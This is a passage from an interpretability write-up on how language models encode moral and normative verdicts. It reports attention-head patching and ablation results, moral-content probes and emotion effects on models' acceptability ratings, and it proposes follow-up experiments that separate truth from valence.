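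The descriptive pairs in that search also differed from the moral pairs in their endings (phrases like "is typically") and their answer words. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with other normative pairs that had the same ending and answer words, the average effect was almost the same for both (a ratio of 1.03, compared with 2.25 before). Moral content therefore did not explain why nearly all the effects had been larger for the moral pairs.

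Liga and colleagues corrected for this by using shares:

share(h) = |e(h)| / sum of |e| over all heads.

The shares on each pair add up to 1, so a pair with large effects overall doesn't make every head look important. The effects of separate heads don't necessarily add up to their combined effect, so a share is not literally the part of the verdict that a head produces.

In each model, they selected the ten heads with the largest difference between moral and descriptive pairs in the first search. They then tested these heads on the 227 new pairs, because heads chosen partly by chance on one set would look more specific on that set than they are.

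### The same heads for every kind of norm

Liga and colleagues ran the test in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the selected heads' average share on moral pairs by the same heads' average share on other normative pairs. Across the models, this ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie inside the range the researchers defined in advance as showing no meaningful specificity.

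Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they do more than detect that word. When the researchers chose new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, with "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was only 1.04, so the first search had not simply missed the moral heads. Heads chosen on the other normative pairs favoured those pairs by a ratio of 1.01.

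Patching shows that a head can change the verdict, but not that the model relies on that head. To test this, Liga and colleagues replaced the output of all ten heads with its average over many prompts, which removes the information they carry about a particular phrase. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the preference by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs.

They repeated the removal on 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. This cut the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for removing ten random heads. The models could still tell the two classes apart fairly well. The median AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.86 in one prompt and from 0.93 to 0.87 in another. By the earlier formula, these drops correspond to a reduction of only about 16% to 24% in the distance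 between the classes, measured in standard deviations, so the removal compressed the scores more than it reduced the models' ability to separate the classes. All the scenarios are moral, so this test can't show whether the heads are specific to morality. The labels record what annotators accept, so the test can't separate moral truth from approval either.

Part of the heads' effect may also come from the answers being evaluative words. When the models instead chose between the two versions of a pair by answering "A" or "B", removing the heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. However, removing the selected heads had a larger effect than removing every random set in only 6 of the 14 models.

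Liga and colleagues computed a single direction by subtracting the mean activation for the worse versions of the normative pairs from the mean for the better versions. Adding this direction at the last token of held-out pairs raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. A direction computed only from moral pairs was similar to one computed from other normative pairs, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94.

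These results could reflect a general direction for "good" and "bad", or one that makes favourable words more likely. Adding the direction raised the scores of both versions of a pair, so the test doesn't show that the model became better at distinguishing good conduct from bad.

### Recognizing a moral matter

Models can identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues showed them a few examples, then had them complete "is a matter of" after a phrase. The models chose the same standard as the annotators 81% to 92% of the time. The distinction also holds when the topic stays the same. In one set of pairs, only the person at risk changes, as between driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" and "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version in 90% of these.

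Information that something is a moral matter has little influence on a model's verdict, and a model can represent it largely separately from whether the thing is right or wrong. Liga and colleagues tested eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They derived a direction for words such as "morality" and "ethics", using a method that estimates, at each layer, which words the model is likely to produce next. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

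Probes for moral content detect only whether a sentence is about a moral matter. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on 240 pairs of sentences, each made up of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. Each probe covered one type of moral concern from a psychological theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, every probe was at least 87.5% accurate at every layer, including the first.

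This accuracy does not measure how well the probe separates right acts from wrong ones. Kind and cruel acts both count as moral content, so the care probe should give a high score both to comforting a frightened patient and to taunting one.

The six directions partly overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Directions for six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment, averaged only 0.013. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of individually matched ones, the average rose to 0.53. An unmatched comparison can therefore produce a shared direction that has nothing to do with morality.

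The overlap among the moral directions could still come from emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Testing this would require several sets of emotional but non-moral sentences, each with matched neutral ones, which the study did not include. The study also did not compare its steering and removal results with those from random directions.

The choice of neutral examples also affected Liga and colleagues' search for moral features with sparse autoencoders. They first looked for features that separated moral from neutral prompts, but most of the neutral prompts ended in "is typically" instead of "is morally". The features they found mostly detected the word "morally". On new pairs in which "is morally" also followed the descriptive phrases, the features were 70% to 99% as active on those phrases as on moral ones. Without "morally", their activity on moral phrases fell to between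 1% and 33% of its previous level.

The word "morally" also makes the verdict form at a later layer. With it in the prompt, the last token first carried half of the model's preference at about 67% of the model's depth, compared with 53% without it. A probe at a fixed layer might therefore read a nearly complete verdict without the word and an incomplete one with it.

### Good and bad luck

The selected heads' share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones. The heads might be specialized for judging conduct, or the difference might come from subject matter, since the normative pairs were about what people do and the descriptive pairs were all about things, such as harvests and strawberries. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing the raffle at a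 village fair.

The table gives the selected heads' share as a multiple of the share of ten random heads.

| | Moral | Other normative | Good or bad luck for a person | Good or bad things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without "morally" | 4.36 | 4.86 | 4.88 | 4.01 |
| With "morally" | 5.44 | 5.47 | 4.97 | 4.59 |

Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on the luck pairs as on the normative pairs. The difference was between phrases about people and phrases about things, and was unrelated to judging conduct.

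This matters for whether the pathway carries approval or valence, in the broad sense of how good or bad a situation is. Losing a raffle is unfortunate, but nobody disapproves of the person who loses. If the heads mainly carried approval of conduct, their share should have been smaller on the raffle pair than on one about rudeness. It was not smaller without the word "morally", so valence seems a better description of what they carry.

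With "morally", the share was about 11% larger on normative pairs than on luck pairs. This difference could reflect a separate signal for approval, but it might come from how well the word fits, because "Losing the raffle is morally" is a strange sentence to complete. The evidence on these pairs is also a little weaker because three language models, rather than the human annotators, checked them.

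Equal shares also don't prove that the heads carry the same signal in both cases, because a head can carry several kinds of information. In 83% of cases, a classifier could identify from the selected heads' output which of the five standards a pair involved, although it did equally well with random heads.

A researcher could separate approval from valence by using pairs in which the better act has the less pleasant description. "Nagging a lonely widower into protecting his savings" is better conduct than "Charming a lonely widower into surrendering his savings", but "nagging" is the less pleasant word. If copying a head's output from the nagging version raised the score, the head would carry approval of the act more strongly than the tone of the word. If it lowered the score, tone would be the better explanation.

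### Emotions and moral verdicts

If valence and moral verdicts share a pathway, an emotion that has little to do with an act might affect how a model judges it. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* supports this. Saim and Jiang had GPT-5.1 add an emotion to 4,678 contested situations from an online forum, with openings such as "Feeling joy". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them.

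Qwen-3-8B's ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings changed much less (+0.12 and −0.24). In Gemini-3-Flash, positive emotions lowered the ratings slightly.

A general shift in ratings might mean only that the model rated every claim higher or lower, regardless of whether it was reasonable. Saim and Jiang therefore also used groups of four similar claims from ETHICS about what people deserve. For example, someone can reasonably expect their boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their birthday, but not because they cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotion, so a uniform shift would still leave the reasonable claims with higher ratings. Negative emotions reversed this order, giving the unreasonable claims the higher average rating, in 20% of the groups for Llama-3.1-8B and 3% for GPT-5.1.

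Four human annotators who rated 100 of the forum situations did not show the same pattern. Their ratings averaged 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one annotator rated situations higher with positive emotions and lower with negative ones. Four people are too few to establish how people in general respond, but the comparison suggests that the models' shifts don't simply reproduce ordinary human judgment.

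But the shifts are not necessarily mistakes, because an emotion can be evidence about a person's motives, and a model that uses that evidence may be judging a slightly different act.

These are behavioural results, so they don't show whether the emotion affects the verdict through the heads that Liga and colleagues identified. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so a researcher could test this directly in that model by taking two versions of a situation that differ only in the emotion, such as "Feeling joy" and "Feeling fear", and copying the output of the selected heads from one to the other. If this removed much more of the difference in ratings than copying the output of random heads did, emotion and moral judgment would share at least that part of the pathway.

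### The missing factual pairs

The study by Liga and colleagues doesn't test true and false factual claims, so it can't show whether the pathway also carries information about whether a claim is true. The pairs about evidence come closest, but they concern how well someone handles information. For example, trusting a surprising statistic is careless even if the statistic is correct.

A fourth kind of pair would contain a true and a false claim. To separate truth from valence, some pairs should differ only in truth, some should have a true version that is good news, and others a true version that is bad news. Suppose that a researcher copies a head's output from the true version to the false one and measures whether "correct" becomes more likely relative to "incorrect". If the later parts of the model treat valence as evidence of truth, as a shared axis for "good" and "true" would suggest,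 the results should be:

| True version | False version | Head carries truth | Head carries valence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim that spiders have eight legs | The claim that spiders have six legs | More "correct" | No change |
| The claim that exercise strengthens the lungs | The claim that exercise weakens the lungs | More "correct" | More "correct" |
| The claim that smoking weakens the lungs | The claim that smoking strengthens the lungs | More "correct" | More "incorrect" |

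The exercise and smoking pairs use the same two verbs in opposite roles, so a head that carries only the difference between "strengthens" and "weakens" can't push both answers towards "correct". The researcher should report each effect's sign as well as its share. Shares use absolute values, so a head that carries truth and one that carries valence could have equal shares on the smoking pair.

The answer words also need to change. The positive list that Liga and colleagues used contains "right" and "correct" alongside "good" and "great". This works for conduct but not for claims, because a claim can be correct and still describe something bad, as "The claim that smoking weakens the lungs" does. Using one list for accuracy and another for quality would show whether a head affects judgments of truth, judgments of value or both. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to apply both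 lists to all four kinds of pair.

The spider pairs provide the clearest test of whether the pathway is general. If the selected heads had about the same share on these pairs as ten random heads, the pathway would probably be used only for evaluation. If they had four or five times that share, as they do on the other kinds of pair, they would also contribute to judgments of truth, or to any choice between a favourable and an unfavourable word.

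To help separate those two possibilities, researchers could steer the model along the direction from the normative pairs and ask the reversed questions proposed earlier for the shared axis. If steering makes the model treat a claim as more likely to be true, "yes" should become more likely for "Is it true?" and less likely for "Is it false?". If it only promotes favourable words, "yes" should become more likely for both.
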